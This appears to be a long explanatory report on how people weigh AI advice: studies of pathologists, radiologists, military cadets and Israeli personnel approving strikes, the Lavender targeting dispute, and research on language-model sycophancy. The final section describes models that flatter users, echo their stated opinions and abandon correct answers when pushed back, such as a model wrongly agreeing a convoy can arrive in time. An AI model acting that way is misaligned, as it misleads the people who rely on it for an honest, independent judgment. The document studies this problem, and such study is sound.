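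The people who kept their diagnosis when the AI disagreed are better evidence of bias, since they lost much less confidence than people gained from agreement. But people who had a low opinion of the AI, or strong reasons for their own diagnosis, were more likely to keep it and also had less reason to lose confidence. The researchers did not score the diagnoses for accuracy, so we can't tell how much confidence was justified.

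Participants also took about 4.7 seconds to decide after the AI contradicted them and 2.6 seconds after it agreed. This fits the idea that people look less closely at advice they like, although they also have less to think about when the advice confirms their choice. Whether the AI spoke in a human-like or a mechanical voice made no detectable difference.

Most participants were under 35, many came from the researchers' own circles, and they had no special knowledge of the illnesses they were judging. An executive judging her own industry would probably start with a firmer opinion and change it less often.

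### Pathologists under time pressure

A diagnosis is either kept or changed, but many of a leader's judgments are quantities, such as the size of an enemy force or next year's demand. With these, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice. One common measure is the weight of advice,

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I},$$

where $I$ is the initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate. Someone who starts at 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that moving halfway is generally reasonable when the advice is independent and well meant, but that people typically move only about 30% of the way. In a study of general practitioners who judged cancer risk with an AI, the average was about 54%.

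In the 2024 study, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with estimates from a working AI model, which was very accurate on about half the images and often badly wrong on the rest. For half the images in each round, a ten-second timer appeared on screen, and the image blurred before the time was up.

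The researchers looked for false confirmation in cases where the expert's first and final estimates were both more than five percentage points from the truth. They worked out how much the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate each contributed to the final one.

| | AI within 15 points of first estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
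| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |
| Movement towards the AI (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

When the AI's estimate was close to their own, the experts appear to have relied on it more, and they were more confident in final answers that were wrong. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI triggered confirmation bias.

The weights are less convincing than they look, because the researchers limited the left-hand column, but not the right-hand one, to cases in which the AI and the expert were wrong in the same direction. It is also hard to estimate statistically which of two numbers a person followed when the numbers are close together. The simpler measure in the bottom row shows a much smaller difference. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the movement may have come from experts seeing an image afresh after two weeks.

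A separate calculation showed that the further an expert's first estimate was from the AI's, the further their final estimate was from it too, with a slope of 0.61. As the researchers acknowledge, this pattern alone doesn't show confirmation bias. An expert who always moved 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate, however far away it was, would produce the same slope.

With a timer, the slope fell from 0.65 to 0.56, while average movement towards the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55. The researchers had expected time pressure to make confirmation bias worse, since hurried people tend to fall back on what they already believe, and they suggest that automation bias may take over when time is short. But the slope would also fall if hurried experts moved further towards all advice and kept the same preference for advice close to their own view. The experiment is therefore better evidence that haste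 increases reliance on AI than that it reduces confirmation bias.

*Stuck on Suggestions*, which appears to analyse the same experiment, found that the AI improved the experts' estimates overall. After seeing the AI's estimates, however, experts replaced correct first estimates with wrong ones at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Rosbach and colleagues also found that experts relied less on the AI if they had more experience or had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

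Time pressure seems to have affected the crew of the Vincennes differently, since they held on to their first idea for seven minutes. This may be because Aegis gave them readings to interpret, while the pathologists had a finished answer they could adopt. A commander who receives a complete recommendation with only minutes to decide may be in a situation more like the pathologists'.

### When the adviser has seen the same evidence

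The executive's system made errors that were independent of hers. Real advisers often work from the same material as the person they advise, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. In a 2023 working paper, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues examined this in an experiment with professional radiologists. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw more information about the patient, then compared the radiologists' judgments with those that correct use of the evidence would have produced.

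Information about the patient improved radiologists' diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not consistently improve them. Agarwal and colleagues attributed this to two errors: radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own readings, and they treated the two as independent even though both were based on the same X-ray.

These two errors can partly cancel when the AI agrees. Suppose a radiologist and an AI are each right 80% of the time about whether a patient has a disease, but misleading images tend to fool both. Suppose that out of 100 cases, both are right in 72, both are wrong in 12, and each is right alone in 8. When they agree, they are right in 72 of 84 cases, or about 86%. A radiologist who believed the AI's errors were independent of their own would expect both to be right in 64 cases and both to be wrong in only 4, and so would be about 94% sure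 when the AI agreed.

Suppose she also underweights the AI. Her own reading gives odds of 4 to 1. The AI's agreement would multiply those odds by 4 if it were independent evidence, but she multiplies them by only 2. She ends with odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%, close to the correct 86%.

When the AI disagrees, nothing offsets her underweighting of its advice. She alone is right in 8 cases and the AI alone is right in 8, so she should be 50% sure. But she divides her odds by 2 instead of 4, which leaves them at 2 to 1, or about 67%. She responds almost correctly to agreement and far too weakly to disagreement. This pattern looks just like confirmation bias, but neither of her errors involves a preference for being told she is right.

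The distinction affects how to correct the radiologist, because telling her to keep an open mind would not teach her that the AI had read the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless such errors can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to have the radiologist decide with the AI's help.

### Agreeing with the reasons but not the conclusion

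An adviser can share a person's conclusion but not their reasons, or the reverse. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied these two kinds of agreement separately. They gave 121 people in Britain and the United States a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics.

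Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and appealed to those values. The second recommended the same option but appealed to a competing value. The third appealed to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite option. Participants most often preferred to ask the third adviser, which received 40% of their choices, about 8 percentage points more than the first and 10 more than the second.

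People may welcome a recommendation that contradicts their view if it is based on what they care about. A chief executive who values her staff's loyalty might listen to the argument that closing a factory would protect the remaining jobs, but ignore the argument that it would raise the share price.

But Park and colleagues inferred each participant's favoured option from the questionnaire, and people with the same values can make different decisions. Some participants who chose the "opposing" adviser may therefore have agreed with its recommendation. Choosing an opposing adviser also doesn't mean changing one's mind, because a person can enjoy hearing the other side and still do what they had planned.

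The preference weakened when participants imagined using the same advisers for new tasks, from giving advice to drafting messages and acting on the participant's behalf. Their choices shifted by about 13 points towards the adviser that agreed on everything, relative to the one that shared only their reasons, although no adviser was a consistent favourite. The share who refused all three rose from 12% when the adviser would only be consulted to 38% when it would act for them.

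## How do soldiers and officers respond to AI recommendations?

In most of the few experiments with military participants, soldiers and trainee officers kept to their own judgment or preferred human sources. This counts against the idea that soldiers accept whatever a computer recommends, though critics of military AI often expect them to defer to it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), for example, lists automation bias among the ways AI can erode a commander's ability to apply the laws of war. But the experiments don't show that soldiers weigh AI advice well, because a person who ignores advice may simply be attached to a first impression.

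### Identifying aircraft with an AI or a human analyst

The largest of these experiments began with civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile before and after receiving advice, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to army cadets. The civilians had five practice rounds, with no time limit and with feedback on each answer, then ten test rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. The last five test rounds were harder, and some pictures hid one of the three features completely.

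The advice came in a short message that said the AI or human analyst had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right or wrong. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because people who know nothing about it tend to be wary and people who know a lot understand its limits. The results broadly fitted this prediction. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most experienced. Horowitz and Kahn also predicted that people who felt confident at the task would pay less attention to any adviser, whether human or AI.

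In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. They rejected correct advice in 44.4% of cases, compared with 45.1% for the survey group. On these figures, cadets were less prone to automation bias but about as prone to algorithm aversion.

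Defense One (2026) suggested that West Point's efforts to teach cadets about AI had worked. Cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on a short test of AI knowledge, but neither a participant's background in AI nor their attitude towards it significantly predicted whether they followed wrong advice. The study therefore gives little direct support to Defense One's suggestion. Defense One also called the adviser a "mistaken chatbot", but participants saw only a short message and could not question it.

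The two groups also differed in other ways. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 236 volunteered. The public sample took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay matters little, since recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but three years of news about chatbots and their mistakes may have changed how readily people trust an AI's correction.

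Cadets were also better at the task, answering correctly 77% of the time in the practice rounds. The public were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to keep a first answer. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference between the groups after adjusting for practice scores, although five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

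### What the percentages count

The figures of 3.9% for the cadets (20 of 516 rounds) and 9.0% for the public (143 of 1,592) understate how often wrong advice succeeded, because the totals match the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice, right or wrong. Among the public, 702 people played five easier rounds each, for 3,510 rounds, and an AI advised in about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580.

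Those rates cover all rounds, including the ones where the advice was right. Since about half the advice was wrong, the rate was about twice as high when people actually received wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues also compared the groups using a regression, a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. It used only the 870 rounds with wrong advice and put the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These figures are more useful to a commander who wants to know how often officers will go along with an AI that has made a mistake.

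The rate for rejecting correct advice has a more serious problem. If half the advice was correct, cadets received correct advice in about 258 of the 516 rounds. Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections, which would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost 90% of the time. But correct advice contradicts a person only when their first answer is wrong, and cadets had been wrong in only 23% of practice rounds.

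In most of these "rejections", therefore, the cadet had probably answered correctly, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the answer. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to it, so they count a participant who agreed with the AI from the start the same way as one who ignored its advice. The figure for the public, 718 rejections in about 796 rounds, has the same problem.

The share of corrections that cadets accepted depends on how often their first answers were right. As a rough estimate, if they were right 77% of the time in the test as well, correct advice would have contradicted them in about 59 rounds. They switched in about 29 (258 minus 229), so they would have accepted about half the corrections. If the time limit had cut their accuracy to 65%, correct advice would have contradicted them in about 90 rounds, and they would have accepted only about a third. We can't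 tell from the published 44.4% which case is right, and its closeness to the public's 45.1% doesn't show that the two groups were equally stubborn.

It is also hard to call a refusal a mistake, because the researchers generated advice that was right only half the time, which is no better than guessing between two answers. A cadet who ignored every message would have scored higher than one who always obeyed. Participants had no reason to suspect that the advice was so unreliable, especially when the message described a well-tested system.

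### Distrust of algorithms or attachment to a first answer?

An officer who rejects an AI's correct advice may distrust algorithms, which is algorithm aversion. Or the officer may be attached to their first answer and would have ignored a human analyst too, which is closer to confirmation bias.

The officer may also have reasoned well and been unlucky. A cadet who is right 77% of the time should switch only if she thinks the adviser is right more often.

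Kahn and colleagues found that cadets switched answers in 6.5% of cases with an AI adviser and 6.1% with a human one, a difference that was not statistically significant. If cadets kept their first answers mainly because they distrusted algorithms, they should have switched more often with the human adviser. They did not, even though they were more likely to disagree than agree that AI is more accurate than people, while the public leaned toward agreeing.

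Cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when its testing was described as still under way (4.6%). This could mean that they were fairly sure of their own answers and gave way only to an adviser that seemed better, or that they were too sure of their answers but could still be persuaded.

A stronger design would vary the prior belief as well as the source. For example, researchers could show some participants the AI's advice before the picture, so they would have no first answer to defend. The percentages below are invented to show how the two explanations would differ.

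| Share who reject correct advice | AI advises after the first answer | Human advises after the first answer | AI advises before the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People mainly distrust algorithms | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| People mainly defend their first answer | 60% | 60% | 30% |

An experiment that includes only the first column can't show which explanation is right. The aircraft task included the first two columns, which is enough to show that cadets didn't single out the AI, but not how much committing to an answer made them stubborn. Results from the third column can also be hard to interpret, because advice that comes first can anchor people, meaning that they adjust too little from the first answer they see. They might accept more advice for that reason, and not because they had no earlier answer to defend.

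Asking participants how confident they are before they see the advice would also help distinguish attachment to a first answer from distrust of algorithms. Participants attached to their first answers should resist most when they feel surest, whoever gives the advice, while those who distrust algorithms should resist the AI more than the human even when they are unsure.

Many studies of refusal lack these comparisons. The U.S. Army's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* describes research in which most people failed to use AI advice that was always right. This was a mistake, but the refusals alone can't show whether people underrated the AI or overrated themselves.

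### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied a higher-stakes decision, whether to approve a military strike. They built a close replica of an AI system that a military has used for targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants read about possible strikes, with intelligence from either the AI system or human intelligence officers, and decided whether to approve them.

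In experiments described in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from humans than when it came from an algorithm. The gap was most noticeable when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap, though the abstract says only that explanations "reduced" aversion to the algorithm. The experiments found no evidence of automation bias, but he notes that a single study has clear limitations.

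This is better evidence of distrust of algorithms than the cadets' refusals. The researchers compared reactions to AI and human sources, and the groups should have held much the same views about the enemy and about when a strike is justified, so attachment to those views can't easily explain why they reacted differently. However, the experiment doesn't show what officers do when an AI contradicts a judgment they have already made about a particular target, because participants responded to a proposal rather than revising their own answer.

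A preference for human intelligence does not rule out automation bias. Suppose only half the proposed strikes were justified, and participants approved 80% of those based on human intelligence and 70% of those based on AI. They would trust the AI less than the humans but still far too much. To detect over-reliance, researchers need to know which strikes participants should have refused. They need the same information to detect algorithm aversion, because rejecting a bad strike is not an error.

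It is also unclear why detail closed the gap. A commenter on Schneier's post, summarising the article, wrote that the second experiment added three pieces of source data to each strike scenario. If so, the finding depends on comparing two separate experiments, and other differences between them may have contributed. According to the abstract, the explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. But details can also make a recommendation more persuasive without making it more accurate, and a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the additional strikes are justified. Explanations had no effect on trust among the Dutch police officers who tried a predictive policing system.

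The same reader reported that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. This seems to be the closest the study came to measuring what participants wanted to do before they received the recommendation. Officers who already want to strike may need little persuasion from an AI or anyone else.

Other research also suggests that soldiers are cautious about trusting AI. Brookings' *Trust but verify* reports that American troops' willingness to work with AI depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations, though it studied attitudes, not decisions about particular targets. In contrast, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, concluded that people trust AI too much, based on two experiments in which participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians. A life-or-death setting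 therefore does not by itself make people sceptical of a machine.

### Australian trainees and labelled video

In the aircraft task, the advice arrived after participants had answered. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested AI labels that appeared while participants were still watching, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* In their study, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy played a gunner covering a patrol with a remotely controlled weapon. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person appeared, and could click a mouse to shoot. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

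Some clips had on-screen labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Other clips had no labels. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to how often trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations: they had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and people tend to trust their own eyes over second-hand information.

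In one series of clips, a person came out of a cabin and approached a member of the patrol while holding either a rifle or a camera. The published model implies that, in the sharper footage, trainees made the right decision about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle but only about 29% when the person had a camera, meaning that they usually shot the person with the camera.

Correct labels should have helped most in those clips, but Dobos and colleagues detected no benefit. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a modest one. Given the margin of error, correct labels could have raised or lowered the share of right decisions about the person with the camera by as much as eight or nine percentage points. In the second series, where a person walked past with a gun or a phone, trainees decided correctly about 95% of the time in the sharper footage, so labels could have improved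 their decisions only slightly.

The trainees' mistakes may have come from what they expected to see. Their briefing described a hostile area where civilians carried weapons and mixed with enemy fighters. A trainee who expected a gunman might have seen one and disregarded the label, much as the Vincennes crew held to their belief that they were under attack. The experiment can't confirm this because it recorded no judgments before the labels appeared and included no clips with the same labels from a human spotter. Some trainees may have distrusted the labels, been sure of what they saw, or not read the labels in time.

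### The dispute over Lavender

These cautious participants seem very different from the officers in press reports about Lavender, an AI program that Israeli forces have used in Gaza. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call first reported on it in April 2024, according to *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* (Sharma, 2024). Responsible Statecraft describes it as giving every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a Hamas militant. GZERO Media's *Israel's lethal AI* reports that anonymous intelligence officials claimed Lavender had identified 37,000 potential targets and had an error rate of 10%. This is Beirut's *Algorithms, Lavender and the Art of War*, which links the reports to automation bias, says that several soldiers reportedly approved targets within seconds and made few changes. *Black Box Warfare* itself mentions reports of approvals in as little as 20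 seconds.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this account. In a statement quoted by Today in the Markets, the IDF called the system a database that analysts used to verify targets they had already identified, and said its procedures required an individual assessment of each target. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. They cite a Washington Post investigation and attribute what happened with Lavender to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

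*Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, urges similar caution about claims for another Israeli system, Habsora (the Gospel). It reports that the IDF aims for a "complete match" between Habsora's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. A match adds little assurance if the analyst has already seen Habsora's recommendation or works from the same faulty intelligence.

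The 10% figure is ambiguous too. Responsible Statecraft calls it a false positive rate, which strictly means the share of non-militants whom the system flags as militants. In a population of more than two million, a 10% rate would produce far more than 37,000 names. The reports presumably mean that about one in ten people on the list was not a militant, or about 3,700 people if the rate held for the whole list.

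Even if officers did approve targets in 20 seconds, the speed alone would not prove automation bias. Some officers may have trusted the software too much. Others may already have believed that almost any man on the list was a militant, in which case the system only confirmed what they thought. Or they may have been following orders, since GZERO Media reports that officers had permission to attack anyone Lavender identified. Kahn and colleagues point out that when procedures direct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not the operator's psychology.

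A commander can also accept a high risk of error knowingly. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), a former British army officer with Israeli military contacts says that target officers were content with a probability of about 80%, and that the figure could fall to 60% for an important target. If those scores are accurate, a commander who acts on 60% should expect four in ten such identifications to be wrong. Accepting that risk is a moral and legal choice about civilian lives, and a commander can make it without misunderstanding the machine. A commander shows automation bias by treating a 60% score as proof, or by assuming without checking that such scores are right 60% of the time. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that analysts should look for other evidence unless the score is close to 100%, and ideally even then.

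To settle the matter, investigators would need records of what each officer thought before seeing the recommendation, how often officers rejected one, and which targets later proved to be mistakes. Neither the anonymous accounts nor the IDF's description of its procedures provides these records.

### How survey conditions differ from combat

Combat could make officers rely on AI more than they do in a survey, partly because of the pace. Georgia Tech (2026) cites a Washington Post report that American forces using AI struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, though many people shared the work and planners had probably prepared some targets in advance. AI can also reduce the number of people who might notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues write that before 2026, an American corps using the Maven targeting system needed only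 20 people to perform about as well as a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. An officer who spends an hour considering each target can't keep up with 50 a day. The AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that people under the time pressure of war end up approving an AI's decisions. The experiments with soldiers don't test this directly, but the pathologists who worked against a timer moved further towards the AI's estimates.

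Soldiers also use a real system for much longer than an experiment lasts. The cadets saw ten aircraft, and half the advice they received was wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when systems were consistently accurate than when their accuracy varied. An officer who has watched a system succeed for months has good reason to trust it, but may also have stopped checking its advice. Patriot operators had learned to trust their software this way before it misidentified friendly aircraft.

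Participants may also be more careful when they know that researchers are studying them. The Israeli personnel had a particular reason for caution, because many of them had probably heard criticism of AI targeting in Gaza. University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description written before the survey, already mentions reports about such targeting. Similarly, the Dutch civil servants had heard about the childcare benefits scandal before they took part in the selective adherence experiment.

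Choices in a survey have no real consequences. An officer who might really kill a family could be more reluctant to trust an algorithm than a survey participant. But refusing a strike in war may let the enemy escape and attack again, which could make the officer more willing to follow a recommendation to strike. So we can't tell from these experiments whether officers in combat would rely on AI more or less than the participants did.

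Rank is another difference, since the West Point and Australian participants were still in training and had not commanded troops in war. Kahn and colleagues call for similar studies of sergeants and of mid- and late-career officers. Experienced officers may be better at spotting bad advice, but they may also hold firmer opinions that the advice could contradict. The tasks were also narrow. Participants identified an aircraft, approved a strike or decided whether to shoot, but none judged a complete AI-generated course of action.

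## Why do language models tend to agree with the person asking?

In the experiments with soldiers, the researchers fixed the advice beforehand, so participants' opinions could not change it. A language model, however, writes its answer after reading the question, which often reveals what the user thinks. If the answer leans towards that view, a leader who wanted a second opinion does not get an independent one.

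### Four kinds of agreement

The simplest form of sycophancy is endorsing an opinion the user has stated. Suppose a chief executive describes a supplier to a model and writes, "I think we should buy it. Do you agree?" The model recommends the purchase. Her finance director sends the same facts but says he is against buying, and the model advises him to wait.

A model may also give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user objects. A planning officer asks whether a convoy travelling at 30 kilometres an hour can cover 120 kilometres in the three hours before dark. The model answers no, because the drive takes four hours. The officer replies that this doesn't sound right but gives no reason, and the model apologises and changes its answer to yes.

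Sometimes the opinion is hidden in the question. If the officer asks how best to use the two weeks before enemy reserves arrive, the model may draw up a two-week schedule without requesting evidence for that estimate. He may not notice that his question contained an assumption.

A model can praise a plan without claiming that it will work. For example, it can call a plan for entering a new market "impressively thorough" and still point out that the plan has no budget for staff. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, distinguish this kind of flattery from abandoning a correct answer in order to agree.

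A model that does one of these things doesn't necessarily do the others. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) describes an earlier set of tests, Syco-bench, in which models' scores on the different parts were only weakly correlated (below 0.3). A vendor's claim that its model is "not sycophantic" therefore means little unless the vendor says which behaviour it tested.

### Changing only the user's opinion

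If a chief executive favors buying a supplier and a model recommends it, the model may be repeating the executive's opinion, or the purchase may be a good idea. To find out which, researchers ask the same question again and change only the opinion stated in the prompt.

Celebi and colleagues tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, asking each question once plainly and once with a confident false claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician. GPT-4 adopted the false answer 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 18%. GPT-5 adopted it only 4% of the time. Models generally resisted the false claims better in elementary mathematics than in international law, which is closer to what leaders ask about.

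This method needs questions with known answers, and nobody knows in advance whether an acquisition will pay off. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoid the problem by pushing the model in both directions and measuring how far its answers follow. For yes-or-no questions, their score is

$$S = \log_{10}\left(\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user favours yes}) + \tau}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user favours no}) + \tau}\right),$$

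where $P$ is the share of questions to which the model answers yes, and $\tau$ is a tiny constant (one in a million) that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a user asks a model whether each of 100 proposed acquisitions will pay off. The model answers yes to 80 when the user adds "It is certainly the case", and to 20 when the user adds "It is certainly not the case". Its score is $\log_{10}(0.8/0.2)$, or about 0.60. A model unaffected by the user's opinion would score 0, one that answered yes ten times as often after the first phrase as after the second would score 1, and one that answered yes less often after the first phrase would have a negative score.

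Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on 500 prompts from each of three tasks. When models judged who was at fault in a personal dispute, average scores ran from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. A score of 0.52 means the model gave a verdict about 3.3 times as often when the user favoured it as when the user opposed it. Scores were higher when models chose the better of two written answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest average on that task, 0.25, and Mistral averaged 1.35. On contested yes-or-no questions, Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.66, but Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned slightly against the user, at −0.06.

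Models generally followed users more when the users sounded more certain. Instructions such as "Consider that it's certainly A" had the strongest effect. When Llama 4 Scout chose between two answers, its score for instructions rose from 0.28 with "maybe" to 1.83 with "certainly". Its score for questions such as "Isn't it certainly A?" stayed close to zero.

Very high scores are hard to interpret. Mistral scored 5.97 with one phrasing, which is possible only if it never chose answer A after the user said that A was certainly not better. Choosing A even once in 500 prompts would have kept the score below 2.7. The score is this high mainly because of the constant $\tau$. If $\tau$ had been one in a thousand, the same answers would have scored about 3.

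Bhalla and Gligorić treat all these shifts as sycophancy, because a user's certainty adds no facts. That is reasonable when a stranger comments on someone else's dispute. But a sales director's certainty about her own customers is some evidence, and a good human adviser would take it into account. The score measures only how far a model follows the user, so it doesn't show how much of that is justified.

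Simply counting changed answers can also mislead. Suppose two models each prefer the correct one of two options, the first with 73% confidence and the second with 95%. A user's mistaken opinion cuts the odds on the correct option by a factor of about 7.4 in both models. The first model's confidence falls to 27%, so it changes its answer. The second model's confidence falls to 73%, so it keeps its answer and appears unaffected by the opinion.

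Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that later training made models much surer of their answers. As a result, the models changed fewer answers when a question included someone's opinion, even though the opinion influenced them no less than before. That confidence also makes models less likely to accept a user's correction when they are wrong.

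### Which stage of training is responsible?

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but isn't yet a dependable assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, they use pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the better one. They often do this with a reward model, a second program that learns to predict which answers people will prefer.

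*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023) traced sycophancy to preference training. According to Celebi and colleagues, Sharma's team analysed about 15,000 comparisons between answers and estimated that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6%. A model that learns to please its raters would then learn to agree with them.

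Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically how a small preference can have a large effect. In a simple case, a model either agrees with a user's false belief or corrects it, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer $d$ points above every correcting one. Their result then becomes

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{correct})} \times e^{\beta d},$$

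where $\beta$ measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. If $\beta d = 1$, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 2.7. A model that agreed half the time before training would agree 73% of the time afterwards, but one that agreed 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time. Preference training therefore amplifies a habit that the model already has, and does so most where the model was undecided.

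In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of that habit by testing three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. In the table, higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after a rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
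| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with a stated opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Validates the user or accepts their framing | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

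Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training and fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

The 92% figure understates the effect of preference training. It is Tülu 3's score on the opinion test, up from 84.8% before that training. A model that ignored the user's opinion would score about 50%, so preference training increased Tülu 3's lean towards the user by about a fifth, from 34.8 points above that baseline to 42.0.

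A bigger problem is that the study barely tests Sharma and colleagues' claim about human ratings. Most of the preferences used to train OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came from AI systems. According to Blank and colleagues, GPT models judged the answers for Tülu 3 and for about half of the OLMo 3 data. In most of the other OLMo 3 pairs, a large model's answer was assumed to be better than a tiny model's. A company that trains on millions of customers' ratings could get a different result.

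Human preferences could also have influenced the training earlier. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, more advanced models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had already gone through preference training. A small model that copies their answers may learn to be agreeable even if its own answers were never rated.

Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3. They asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then objected to its answers in 11 different ways. The model gave in 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. In Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test, the rate rose only about three points at the same stage. Their rebuttals included arguments and citations, and the fine-tuned model already gave in to them in about 60% of cases, which may have left less room for an increase.

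The preference data for OLMo 3 paired answers from a large model, labelled as better, with answers from a tiny model, labelled as worse. Almost none of the data showed a user disputing a fact, so the trained model was not copying examples of giving in. But the large model gave in to users about 22 times as often as the tiny one. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, the trained model gave in only 0.6% of the time. Developers can therefore accidentally make a model more sycophantic, even when no one has rewarded agreement.

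Preference training can also reduce the problem. In tests, Tülu 3 gave way to pushback less often after preference training than before (Yang et al.; Blank et al.; Yao et al.).

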